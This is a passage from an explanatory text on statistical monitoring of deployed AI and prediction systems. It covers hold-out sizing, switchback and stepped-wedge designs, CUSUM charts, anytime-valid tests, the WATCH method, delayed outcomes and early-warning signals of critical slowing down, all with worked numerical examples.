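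where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0520) / 0.005², or about 31,000 people per group and 62,000 in all.

If the deployer holds out only 1% of people, the hold-out group can be half that size, about 15,000, because the other group is so large that its rate is known almost exactly. But a platform needs about 1.5 million users to detect a harm this small with a 1% hold-out. A service with 100,000 users would have 1,000 people in the group, and the rate of bad outcomes would have to rise from 5% to nearly 7% for the service to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A service that size would do better to hold out a larger share.

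Halving the size of the harm to be detected quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. Randomising doctors instead of patients also increases the number, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.05, a typical value, and each doctor contributes 50 patients, the trial needs 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many patients. All these figures are for a single analysis at the end of the trial, so a deployer who wants to check the results every week needs a sequential test.

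### Switching the system on and off

A deployer can avoid spillover between users by turning the system on and off for everyone at once, with the on and off periods in random order. By 1938, agricultural researchers had used such *switchback* experiments to compare how different diets affected the milk yield of the same cows, and online marketplaces now use them to test prices and matching rules.

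The main bias in a switchback experiment is carry-over from one period to the next. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that compares a simple rule, which sends the nearest driver, with a cleverer one that keeps drivers where they will soon be needed. Just after a switch to the simple rule, the drivers are still well placed, so the simple rule looks better than it is. After a switch back, the clever rule starts with badly placed drivers. Both effects make the experiment underestimate the clever rule's benefit.

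The remedy is to discard the data from just after each switch. If the influence of past decisions shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every hour, only 5% of it remains after three hours. A company that switches every 12 hours could then discard the first three hours after each switch and keep three quarters of its data. Hu and Wager show that halving the error of a simple switchback takes about four times as much data without carry-over, but about eight times as much with it. Discarding the early data reduces this to slightly more than four times.

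Large datasets can give false confidence. If the company switches once a day for four weeks, it may record a million rides, but it has made only 28 random assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) therefore warns against judging an experiment's power by the number of observations alone.

Switchback experiments assume that effects fade, which is their most serious limitation for detecting a slow change from benefit to harm. A week without an AI assistant does not restore the skills that staff have lost over a year, so switching will miss a harm that builds up over months. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) also advises caution where switching is costly or the system is changing rapidly. In a clinic, repeatedly changing the procedure might itself be dangerous.

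### Staggered roll-outs

In a staggered roll-out, or *stepped wedge* trial, every site starts without the system and the sites adopt it in a random order. At each stage, the sites still waiting serve as the comparison. The standard analysis assumes the system has its full effect at once and the effect stays the same. If the effect changes over time, the estimated effect can have the wrong sign, as Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) proved in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*.

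The standard estimate is a weighted average of the effects after one period of use, two periods and so on, but some of the weights are negative. The table applies the formula for these weights to a six-step roll-out, with a realistic degree of similarity among people at the same site. The effects in the table are invented and describe a system that starts out helpful and becomes harmful.

| Periods since the site started | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
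|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Weight in the standard estimate | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The true average effect is −0.5 and the latest effect is −3, but the standard analysis gives +2.2. This estimate is higher than the true effect at any point, because the analysis gives the late harms negative weights and so counts them as benefits.

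The solution is to estimate a separate effect for each length of use, which takes more data. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025) calculates that common designs need roughly 2.5 to 3 times as many people to do this. Late effects are the hardest to measure because only the sites that start earliest reach the longest periods of use. In one six-step design, estimating the effect in the first period of use takes about 100 people per site per period, and in the sixth it takes nearly 800.

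Users of an AI system form habits and lose skills over time after their site adopts it, but a software update reaches all sites on the same date. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2024) shows that analysts who model one kind of change when the other is happening can estimate an effect with the wrong sign. Once every site has adopted the system, no sites remain for comparison. A deployer who wants to detect a later change from benefit to harm should therefore keep a few sites without the system, or plan to withdraw it temporarily from some sites.

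### Interrupted time series

Sometimes everyone gets the system on the same day, for example when a supplier updates it without warning. The deployer can then project the earlier trend forward and compare it with what happened. Suppose monthly complaints were already falling by two each month before launch, and they fall from 50 to 40 in the five months after it. They would have reached 40 anyway if the earlier trend had continued, so the estimated effect is zero.

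The design doesn't require withholding the system from anyone, but it gives the weakest evidence of the four. It needs a long and fairly steady record from before the change, and an analyst can easily mistake the effects of a new policy, a change of season or a different mix of users for effects of the system. A comparison series, such as complaints about a similar service that didn't adopt the system, helps because it shows some of what would have happened without it.

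### When withholding the system is wrong

Withholding a system is hardest to justify when there is good evidence that it prevents serious harm and the deployer could supply it to everyone. A staggered roll-out is often more acceptable in such cases because every site eventually gets the system. If a hospital can't train all its wards at once, choosing the order at random doesn't deprive anyone of something they could otherwise have had.

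But a system that helped last year may not help after three updates. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) argues that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out group. Its example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. If doctors act on the score and a hospital then retrains it on the results, the new version may underestimate the risk for everyone. Women in a hold-out group would receive the best care available without the score, and their records would provide sound data for the next version. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the paper estimates that the best size for this group is about 10,000 women, or 2.6%. The estimate uses synthetic data for how well the score learns, so the exact figure is only illustrative.

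A deployer can weaken the ethical objection to a hold-out by withholding only the latest update, or by agreeing in advance to end the hold-out once the benefit is clear. Neither step would be enough for a system that reliably catches a fatal condition, so the deployer would have to rely on the other designs in that case.

### When the average hides harm to some people

A well-run experiment can still miss harm to a minority of users. If 90% of users gain 0.5 units each and 10% lose 2, the average is a gain of 0.25. The prediction scores in Feng and colleagues' study have the same weakness, since overall accuracy can hold steady while accuracy for a subgroup changes.

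When groups of users differ, a short test can also give a misleading overall result. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows that a new algorithm can keep more users during an A/B test but fewer in the long run. Suppose a service has 800 loyal users, of whom 95% stay each month, and 200 casual users, of whom 50% stay. A new version raises the casual users' rate to 60% and lowers the loyal users' rate to 94%. After one month, the service has 12 more users than it would have had with the old version. After three months it has 3 fewer, and after a year about 51 fewer, because the small loss among loyal users compounds while most of the casual users leave anyway. Separate figures for the two groups would have shown the decline among loyal users in the first month, if the test was large enough to detect a change of one percentage point.

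That condition is hard to meet. To detect the half-point harm from the earlier example in a group that makes up a tenth of users, a platform with a 1% hold-out would need 15 million users instead of 1.5 million. It could instead hold out a larger share of the people most at risk, such as minors on a chatbot service. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and the usual 5% threshold, an average of one group will appear to gain or suffer even if the system affects no one. A deployer should therefore choose the groups before looking at the data.

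## Detecting a change soon after it happens

Checking one group of users many times produces false alarms, just as checking many groups does. Suppose a deployer tests every morning, at the usual 5% level, whether yesterday's estimate of the effect differs from normal. If nothing changes, one test in 20 still raises an alarm on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If each test instead uses all the data since launch, the tests share data, so false alarms build up more slowly. The chance of at least one is then about 14% after 5 equally spaced tests, 19% after 10 and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% if the testing never stops.

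A stricter limit reduces false alarms but makes small, lasting changes harder to find. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a chart that raises an alarm only when a single observation is more than three standard deviations from normal. This chart gives a false alarm about every 370 observations, but takes 44 observations, on average, to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation. Sequential methods detect such shifts faster because they add up the evidence from successive observations.

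### The cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the best-known of these methods, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. Imagine an AI tutor that raises pupils' weekly quiz scores by 2 points on average, compared with a hold-out group. The weekly estimates of this effect have a standard deviation of 2 points, so a fall of one standard deviation would wipe out the benefit. To watch for a fall, the school updates a running total each week:

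1. Subtract the new estimate from 2 and divide by the standard deviation. This gives the shortfall, z.
2. Subtract an allowance, k, which is usually half the shift the school wants to detect. Here k = 0.5.
3. Add the result to last week's total, but set the total to zero if it would be negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold, h. Here h = 5.

The total in week t is Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k). In the invented series below, the true effect falls from 2 to −1 after week 6.

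| Week | Estimated effect | Shortfall z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 8 | −2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | −1.4 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 11 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 12 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the sixth week of harm. A three-standard-deviation limit would not have raised an alarm by then, because the worst single estimate was only 2.3 standard deviations below normal. While nothing changes, the allowance lowers the total by an average of 0.5 a week, which keeps it near zero. Without the reset, a long run of good weeks would build up a large negative total and hide a later decline.

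We can also use the chart to estimate when the change began. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, dates it to the first observation after the total was last at zero, which here is week 7. The average effect since then is −0.9, so the tutor now seems to be doing harm. But with only six weeks of data, the standard error is about 0.8, so a small benefit is still possible.

An alarm shows only that the effect has probably fallen. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) sets the reference point halfway between an acceptable level and an unacceptable one. For the tutor, those levels are 2 and 0, so the reference point is 1. Any lasting effect below 1 tends to push the total up, so an effect of 0.8 would eventually cause an alarm even though pupils were still benefiting.

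### What faster detection costs

The school's chart detects only declines. A two-sided chart keeps a second total for improvements, which halves the average time between false alarms. The table gives the average number of observations before an alarm, which *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* calculated. Both CUSUM charts are two-sided, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation limit | CUSUM | CUSUM with head start |
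|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM detects small shifts much sooner than the simple limit and gives fewer false alarms. The simple limit is slightly faster for very large shifts, so many organisations run both. The CUSUM can also be given a head start, which means its total begins at half the threshold instead of zero. This is useful just after a repair or rollback, when the deployer has particular reason to suspect that something is still wrong.

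A chart that averages 465 observations between false alarms gives one about every nine years with weekly estimates, but every 15 months with daily ones. False alarms come at irregular intervals, so a deployer with daily estimates has slightly more than a 50% chance of getting one in the first year. If the deployer runs a separate daily chart for each of 20 groups of users, it will get a false alarm about every 23 days on average.

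An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Maghsoodloo sets out, shows what happens at other thresholds. For a one-sided chart, the average number of observations before an alarm is

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the shift minus the allowance and b is the threshold plus 1.166. With a threshold of 4 and no shift, Δ is −0.5 and b is 5.166, which gives 338 observations, or 169 for a two-sided chart. With a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5 and the answer is 8.3. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 therefore saves about two observations and makes false alarms nearly three times as frequent. The reverse is usually a better bargain. Each extra unit of threshold adds about two observations to the delay, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially.

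More precise estimates can shorten the delay without adding false alarms. If the deployer quadruples the number of people in both groups, the standard deviation of each estimate halves. A change that used to equal one standard deviation now equals two, so the average delay falls from about ten observations to four.

Bourazas notes that, among charts with the same rate of false alarms, the CUSUM with an allowance of half the shift detects that shift with the shortest delay. This holds only if the observations are independent and the deployer knows their normal distribution. Estimates from the same users in successive weeks are unlikely to be independent. For a one-sided chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations, Bourazas shows that a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring observations cuts the interval to 38. The usual remedy is to model the correlation and run the CUSUM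 on what the model leaves unexplained. The chart designed for 200 observations also raises an alarm after about 15 if the standard deviation doubles and the average does not change, so an alarm can also mean that the data have become noisier.

### Tests that stay valid whenever one looks

A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes. Some newer tests keep the chance of ever giving one below a limit set in advance, however much data arrives. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) calls these tests *anytime-valid* and uses them to monitor posts on a Reddit forum about the chatbot. The deployer can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any point.

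These tests work like a series of bets. Suppose a chatbot normally gets 10% of answers wrong, and a gambler with £1 bets that the rate has risen to 20%. Each wrong answer doubles the gambler's money, and each right answer multiplies it by 8/9. If the error rate is still 10%, the bets are fair, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching £c is then at most 1/c. Reaching £20 would be strong evidence against the normal rate, since it happens at most 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the rate is 20% from the start, the gambler typically needs about 70 answers to reach £20.

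The guarantee makes late changes slower to detect. After 100 answers at the normal rate, the gambler typically has less than 3p left. If the error rate then doubles, the gambler needs about 150 more answers to reach £20. A deployer can avoid this delay by starting a new gambler at every observation and adding up all the gamblers' money, but this weakens the guarantee. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches £c, false alarms come at least c observations apart on average, and the chance of ever having one is no longer small.

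In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) applied tests of this kind to models that predict which US mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so a model may predict too few early repayments while still correctly identifying the borrowers most likely to make them. Xu therefore monitored the overall level of repayments separately from the slope, which measures how strongly the odds of repayment rise with the model's score. On data from January 2016 to August 2025, the level test raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The test for a slope below the tolerated minimum, which has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, raised no alarm for either model. A bank with these results would adjust the predicted level of repayments without changing the rest of the model.

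A different rule, which looks for any change in the slope, did signal a decline in the frozen model in April 2018. The decline was probably real but within the tolerance Xu had set beforehand. Xu also found that about 70% of the monthly variation in the retrained model's AUC would have occurred even if the slope had stayed constant, although the uncertainty is wide (48 to 100%). A bank that investigated every dip in the AUC would mostly have been reacting to chance and changes in the mix of loans.

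### Separating harmless changes from harmful ones

Many changes in the data are harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If more young adults come to the hospital, the patients will differ from those in the training data, but the predictions may get better because young adults' risk is low and easy to predict. The model could become unreliable if the hospital gets many patients much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe appears that is especially dangerous to children. The paper's monitoring method, also called WATCH, is meant to ignore the first kind of change and raise an alarm for the other two.

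WATCH builds on *conformal test martingales*, which are bets on how strange each new case is. The software scores each case, for instance by the size of the model's error, and ranks that score against past scores. If 4 of 99 past errors were larger than the new one, the new case is in the top 5%, and its p-value is about 0.05. As long as the data keep the same distribution, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so nobody can expect to profit by betting on them. A gambler who bets on small p-values and keeps winning therefore has evidence of a change. In the simplest bet that WATCH uses, a p-value of p multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p. Fourteen cases in a row with a p-value of 0.1 would turn £1 into more than £100.

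Ordinary martingales of this kind also raise alarms for harmless changes. WATCH avoids many of these by giving past cases different weights, so that they resemble the current ones. If the share of young adults has doubled, each young adult in the past data counts about twice as much relative to the rest. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones supplies the weights. The software starts reweighting when a second martingale, which uses only the inputs, detects a change in them. The two together suggest a cause:

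| Inputs-only test | Main test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild change in the inputs, which reweighting can handle |
| Change | Alarm | Inputs too different from the past data |
| No change | Alarm | Changed relation between inputs and outcomes |

This diagnosis can fail when several things change at once. If older patients and a new microbe arrive in the same month, both tests will detect a change, but the table will indicate only the change in the patients' age.

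The limit on false alarms holds only if the weights are correct, and the software has to estimate them. The limit also depends on a condition called *bag sufficiency*, which means that each new case can depend on which cases came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues omitted this condition from earlier versions of the paper and added it after a review of the theory with Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, exposed the gap. The condition holds in the setting they tested, but it may well fail in a feedback loop, where recent events usually matter more than old ones. For example, a person who has just watched ten cooking videos will probably respond to the next one differently from a person who watched them a year ago.

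In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people in US medical spending data after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. Ordinary martingales raised alarms anyway, but WATCH did not. In another experiment, they altered the brightness of photographs. WATCH raised no alarm at mild and moderate levels but did at the most severe one, while ordinary martingales raised an alarm even at the mildest.

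WATCH was also tested on changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which are usually harmful, and compared with an earlier method that directly tracks how often the true value falls outside the predicted range. The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm.

| Data | WATCH, at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm | Direct tracking, same limit | WATCH, 20,000 cases between false alarms | Direct tracking, same interval |
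|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the strict limit, WATCH detected changes more than three times as fast. When both methods were allowed occasional false alarms, its lead was much smaller and disappeared for bicycle hire. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as WATCH throughout, so reweighting reduces unnecessary alarms without slowing detection. But the researchers created the changes, and the true outcomes were available at once. WATCH also monitors only predictions, so to monitor the AI's effect, a deployer would have to apply a sequential test to estimates from a hold-out group or another comparison.

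### The case for formal monitoring in health care

Few medical AI products have even a plan for monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The 9% covers only plans that the review could find. Some hospitals may monitor tools that have no published plan, and some plans may be poor.

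Dolin and colleagues argue that current monitoring is often manual, occasional and reactive, so patients may be harmed before clinicians notice a decline in performance. They want hospitals to use tests with stated rates of false alarms and missed changes. Their procedure first tests whether the data have changed since before deployment. If they have, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen by more than a limit it set in advance on clinical grounds. It then looks for the patient groups most affected. This makes decisions reproducible and gives regulators something to inspect.

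They prefer these tests to three alternatives:

- Continual learning updates the model as data arrive, but it needs frequent outcomes, makes it hard to know which version treated which patient, and can go wrong silently.
- Bayesian change-point detection calculates the probability that a change has occurred, but it relies on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify.
- Conformal martingales fit poorly with hospital data, in which cases from the same site or period resemble each other. They also give little information about the cause of a change.

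WATCH partly addresses the last criticism, since it distinguishes changes in the patients from changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. Dolin and colleagues also assume independent cases within each period they compare, so correlation is a problem for their method as well as for martingales. Their standard tests compare two fixed samples, so a hospital that repeated them every week would accumulate false alarms, as with the daily 5% test, unless it used sequential versions.

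Testing for data changes first is also risky, because such tests can miss real changes when a model uses hundreds of inputs, and a hospital that waits for a significant result may never check performance. The argument for stating error rates in advance is still strong, whichever test a hospital chooses. Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to predictive models and leave out language models. They add that hospitals should track treatment patterns and patients' outcomes, which is closer to measuring the effect.

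### When outcomes arrive late or not at all

All these methods are slower when the outcome takes time to appear. If a hospital measures readmission within 30 days and its weekly CUSUM needs ten estimates, the alarm comes about 14 weeks after the change. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested longer delays with a simulated mental health model. The detector was set to raise an alarm when precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that were correct, fell more than 5% below its starting level. It raised an alarm shortly after the decline began when outcomes were immediate, but it raised none before the simulation ended when outcomes were delayed by months or years, as is realistic in mental health.

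Monitoring the inputs did not help. Tests on the three most influential inputs found no significant change, and a check on all 22 gave scattered alerts unrelated to the decline. Input monitoring can miss a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, because the inputs themselves may look the same as before.

Outcomes can also be scarce because somebody has to pay an expert to determine them. If a deployer has the outcome for only a quarter of cases, the standard deviation of each estimate doubles, so a shift that was one standard deviation is now only half of one. The CUSUM chart then takes an average of 38 observations to detect the shift, up from about 10.

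Dolin and colleagues suggest two ways to get more from a small number of outcomes. One is to have experts label mainly the cases where the model is least certain, and to use a test designed to stay valid despite this selection. The other is to use a substitute that arrives sooner, such as billing codes, laboratory results or 30-day readmission in place of 90-day outcomes. But a substitute can stop tracking the real outcome. For example, if a hospital shortens its follow-up, recorded complications may fall even though patients do no better. The deployer therefore needs to keep checking the substitute against a sample of real outcomes.

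### When trust in the model hides its decline

As with the readmission model, doctors who act on a prediction can prevent the outcome needed for monitoring. An earlier study, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), shows that a hospital can monitor just the patients who received only standard care if treatment decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts. This can also work if doctors use unrecorded information, provided the resulting bias stays constant over time. The hospital then has to monitor outcomes at each level of predicted risk rather than overall accuracy, because these patients are mostly low-risk.

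Researchers developed a CUSUM chart to detect changes in a model's performance soon after they happen, and tested it on the records of 2,434 surgical patients. The model predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, with the chance of a false alarm set at 20%. The chart began to rise in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. The cause remains unclear, because during the COVID-19 pandemic the hospital changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients had surgery, and the virus affected patients' health.

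Monitoring raised no alarm for a version of the model that was retrained after every ten patients. Retraining can prevent an alarm by repairing the model before enough evidence builds up to trigger one. In simulations, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations after a large change. After a small change, fewer than half the runs with retraining produced an alarm. The absence of an alarm is good news in such cases, provided the hospital uses separate patients for retraining and monitoring.

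A monitor's failure to raise an alarm is more dangerous when the cause is too much trust in the model. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who ignored the model, doctors who treated patients in proportion to their predicted risk, and doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When patients' true risks changed at both ends of the scale, greater trust made little difference to the detection delay and may even have shortened it. When the change was concentrated among high-risk patients, too much trust delayed detection substantially, because doctors treated nearly all of those patients and hardly any remained in the monitored group to reveal the wrong predictions.

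Waiting longer may not solve this problem, since most of the patients added each month are low-risk. A hospital that expects changes among high-risk patients needs to collect better data about them. Feng and colleagues suggest warning doctors against over-reliance on the model or, where ethical, withholding its recommendation for some randomly chosen patients.

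## Computing early-warning signals

The detection methods above raise an alarm only after a change has happened. An earlier warning is sometimes possible when a system drifts slowly towards a tipping point, because the system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. This *critical slowing down* shows up in ordinary monitoring data. Its signs are easy to calculate, but it is much harder to tell whether a trend in them is real and what caused it.

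### The simplest model

In the imagined forum where volunteers and an AI assistant answer questions, suppose that about 200 questions are normally waiting for an answer. Let x be the amount by which today's backlog is above or below normal. A fraction k of that deviation survives until tomorrow, and chance adds something new:

x(tomorrow) = k × x(today) + noise

If one day is also one trip round a feedback loop, k is the feedback gain.

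The *lag-1 autocorrelation* is the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. We can find it by multiplying both sides of the equation by x(today) and averaging over many days. The noise is unrelated to today's backlog, so its term averages zero, and the average product is k times the variance of x. Dividing by the variance gives the autocorrelation, which equals k. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) shows this derivation line by line.

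The variance V is the same from one day to the next as long as k stays constant. Squaring both sides and averaging gives V = k²V + σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, so V = σ²/(1 − k²). The recovery time, in which a disturbance shrinks to 37% of its original size, is −1/ln k days.

| k (the lag-1 autocorrelation) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance | 1.3 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 50.3 |
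| Recovery time, in steps | 1.4 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 99.5 |

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) uses a small model to explain why k rises towards 1. The model has a stable state and a point of no return, and its recovery rate is proportional to the gap between them, so recovery slows as the gap closes and stops when the two meet. The paper also simulates a harvested population that collapses at a harvest rate of about 2.604. Increasing the harvest rate from 1 to 2.6 raised the autocorrelation from 0.76 to 0.90 and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091.

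The value of k also depends on how often the deployer takes measurements. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) gives the relation k = e^(−αΔ), where α is the recovery rate and Δ is the time between measurements. If the forum's recovery time doubles from 10 days to 20, k rises from 0.90 to 0.95 in daily data, from 0.50 to 0.70 in weekly data and from 0.05 to 0.22 in monthly data. Analysts who use different intervals should therefore compare recovery times rather than values of k.

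### From raw data to a tested trend

The standard procedure comes from Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*. It has seven steps:

1. Choose a signal that reflects the state at risk, and measure it at equal intervals shorter than the recovery time. Filling gaps by interpolation can create false correlations.
2. Remove trends and cycles, such as quiet weekends. Dakos and colleagues subtracted a smooth curve whose bandwidth was 10% of the record's length. A much narrower bandwidth makes the curve follow the data so closely that it removes the fluctuations as well.
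3. Choose a window. Half the record is a common choice, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 observations.
4. Calculate the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation inside the window, move it forward one step and repeat.
5. Measure the trend in each series of results with *Kendall's tau*. This is the share of pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. In the series 0.50, 0.55, 0.53, 0.60, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 0.67.
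6. Compare tau with its values in *surrogate data*, artificial series that fluctuate like the real one but have constant statistical properties.
7. Repeat the analysis with other windows and bandwidths.

Step 6 matters because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so the results change slowly from one window to the next and a long rise can easily happen by chance.

Dakos and colleagues tried the procedure on a simulated population that was designed to reach a tipping point and collapsed at about step 970. Using only data from before the collapse, they found a tau of 0.94 for autocorrelation, and at most one in 1,000 surrogate series had as strong a trend. The result held for every combination of windows from 25 to 75% of the record and bandwidths from 5 to 200 steps. The trend in standard deviation, the other main signal, was less certain. About 7% of surrogates matched it at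 the original settings, so it narrowly missed the usual 5% level.

The choice of surrogates can change the result. Dakos and colleagues generated theirs from a simple statistical model fitted to the data. Other analysts keep the strength of each frequency in the record but randomise its timing, or shuffle blocks of the record. Du Plessis and colleagues report an argument that a model that predicts each value from the previous two may work better than randomised timing when the record has gaps.

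A deployer who repeats the test as new data arrive will accumulate false alarms. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) describes how to limit these by running the whole monitoring process on each surrogate series and recording the highest value the test statistic reaches. Setting the alarm threshold at a level that only 5% of these highest values exceed limits the chance of any false alarm to about 5%.

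The procedure is also worth testing on data known to contain slowing down. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applied the same analysis to its weather records and to synthetic series with and without slowing recovery towards the end. If a procedure misses slowing down in the synthetic series that contain it, its failure to find any in real data is very weak evidence that none is there.

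### Window rules for control systems

Little guidance exists on choosing windows for machines that constantly correct themselves. van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, offer rules of thumb. They recommend monitoring the controller's output or the response of the motors it drives, because instability is likely to appear in the corrections. The deployer then subtracts a moving average of the last D measurements and calculates the autocorrelation over a window of W measurements, where

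D ≤ Fₛ/(4Fₘ) and W ≥ 8D

Fₛ is the number of measurements per second, and Fₘ is the frequency below which movements belong to normal control. Long windows show lasting changes, and short ones show temporary lapses.

For a simulated cart that balances a pole, the researchers took 100 measurements per second and set Fₘ at 6.25 cycles per second, so D was 4 and W was 32. They then strengthened the force that tips the pole over. When they doubled it, the average error in the pole's angle hardly changed, but the median autocorrelation rose from 0.74 to 0.79. The median reached 0.83 at 2.5 times the normal force. At three times the normal force, the pole fell in 98 of 100 runs.

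The same arithmetic could apply to an AI system that adjusts prices every minute. If swings that take longer than three hours per cycle are normal, D is at most 45 minutes and W is at least six hours. But van Beers and colleagues developed the rules for machines, so they may not work for markets or online platforms and need to be tested there first. The indicator also describes stability only under current operating conditions.

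### How much data a reliable signal needs

Estimates of autocorrelation are noisy. The standard error is about √((1 − k²)/n) for n measurements, according to the formulas in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023). With 100 measurements and a k of 0.9, this is about 0.04. A rise in k from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the recovery time, but 100 measurements before the rise and 100 after would not reliably detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% level, a deployer needs about 900 measurements in each period, or five years of daily data in total.

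The variance is no easier to estimate. It also roughly doubles as k rises from 0.90 to 0.95, but the standard error from 100 measurements is over 40% of the true variance at 0.90 and about 60% at 0.95. Each measurement adds little information because it resembles the one before it. For estimating an average, 100 measurements are about as informative as five independent ones when k is 0.9.

Measuring more often does little to improve the estimated recovery rate once the measurements are much closer together than the recovery time. The relative error is then about √(2 × recovery time/window length), which is 45% for a window of ten recovery times and 10% for a window of 200. A window of 200 recovery times is five and a half years for a forum that recovers in ten days, but 200 seconds for a trading system that recovers in one second. Critical slowing down is therefore a much more realistic warning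 sign for fast systems, provided that the approach to the tipping point lasts long enough to fill several windows. A single window as short as the cart's has a standard error of about 0.1, so detecting a rise from 0.74 to 0.79 requires combining many windows.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, separate three questions: whether the system can slow down before it tips, whether the available data can reveal the slowing, and whether the signal helps predict the outcome. They simulated honeybee colonies that do slow down before collapse. All the indicators they calculated reached statistical significance in records of 10,000 days (27 years), but the researchers conclude that detection takes longer and denser records than practical monitoring usually supplies. In theory, a single bee's health can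 also have a tipping point, but it can't be tracked over time because any reliable way of measuring the bee's health kills it.

### Skewness, flickering and deliberate disturbances

Two further signals do not depend on slowing down. One is *skewness*, the asymmetry of the fluctuations. The forces that move the system are weak near the point of no return, so the system spends longer on that side of its normal state than on the other. If the danger lies below the normal state, low values become more common and skewness falls; if it lies above, skewness rises. An analyst therefore needs to know beforehand which side the danger is on. In the simulation by Dakos and colleagues, skewness fell as expected before the population collapsed, but chance alone would often produce a trend as strong.

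The other is flickering between two states. Dakos and colleagues simulated a population with stronger noise for 10,000 steps. After about step 2,000, the population entered the collapsed state more often. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then fell, because by then the population was spending most of its time in the collapsed state. Someone who saw only the last part of the record might have thought the system was becoming more stable. Flickering is also a late warning, because the system has already been in the state the deployer wants to avoid.

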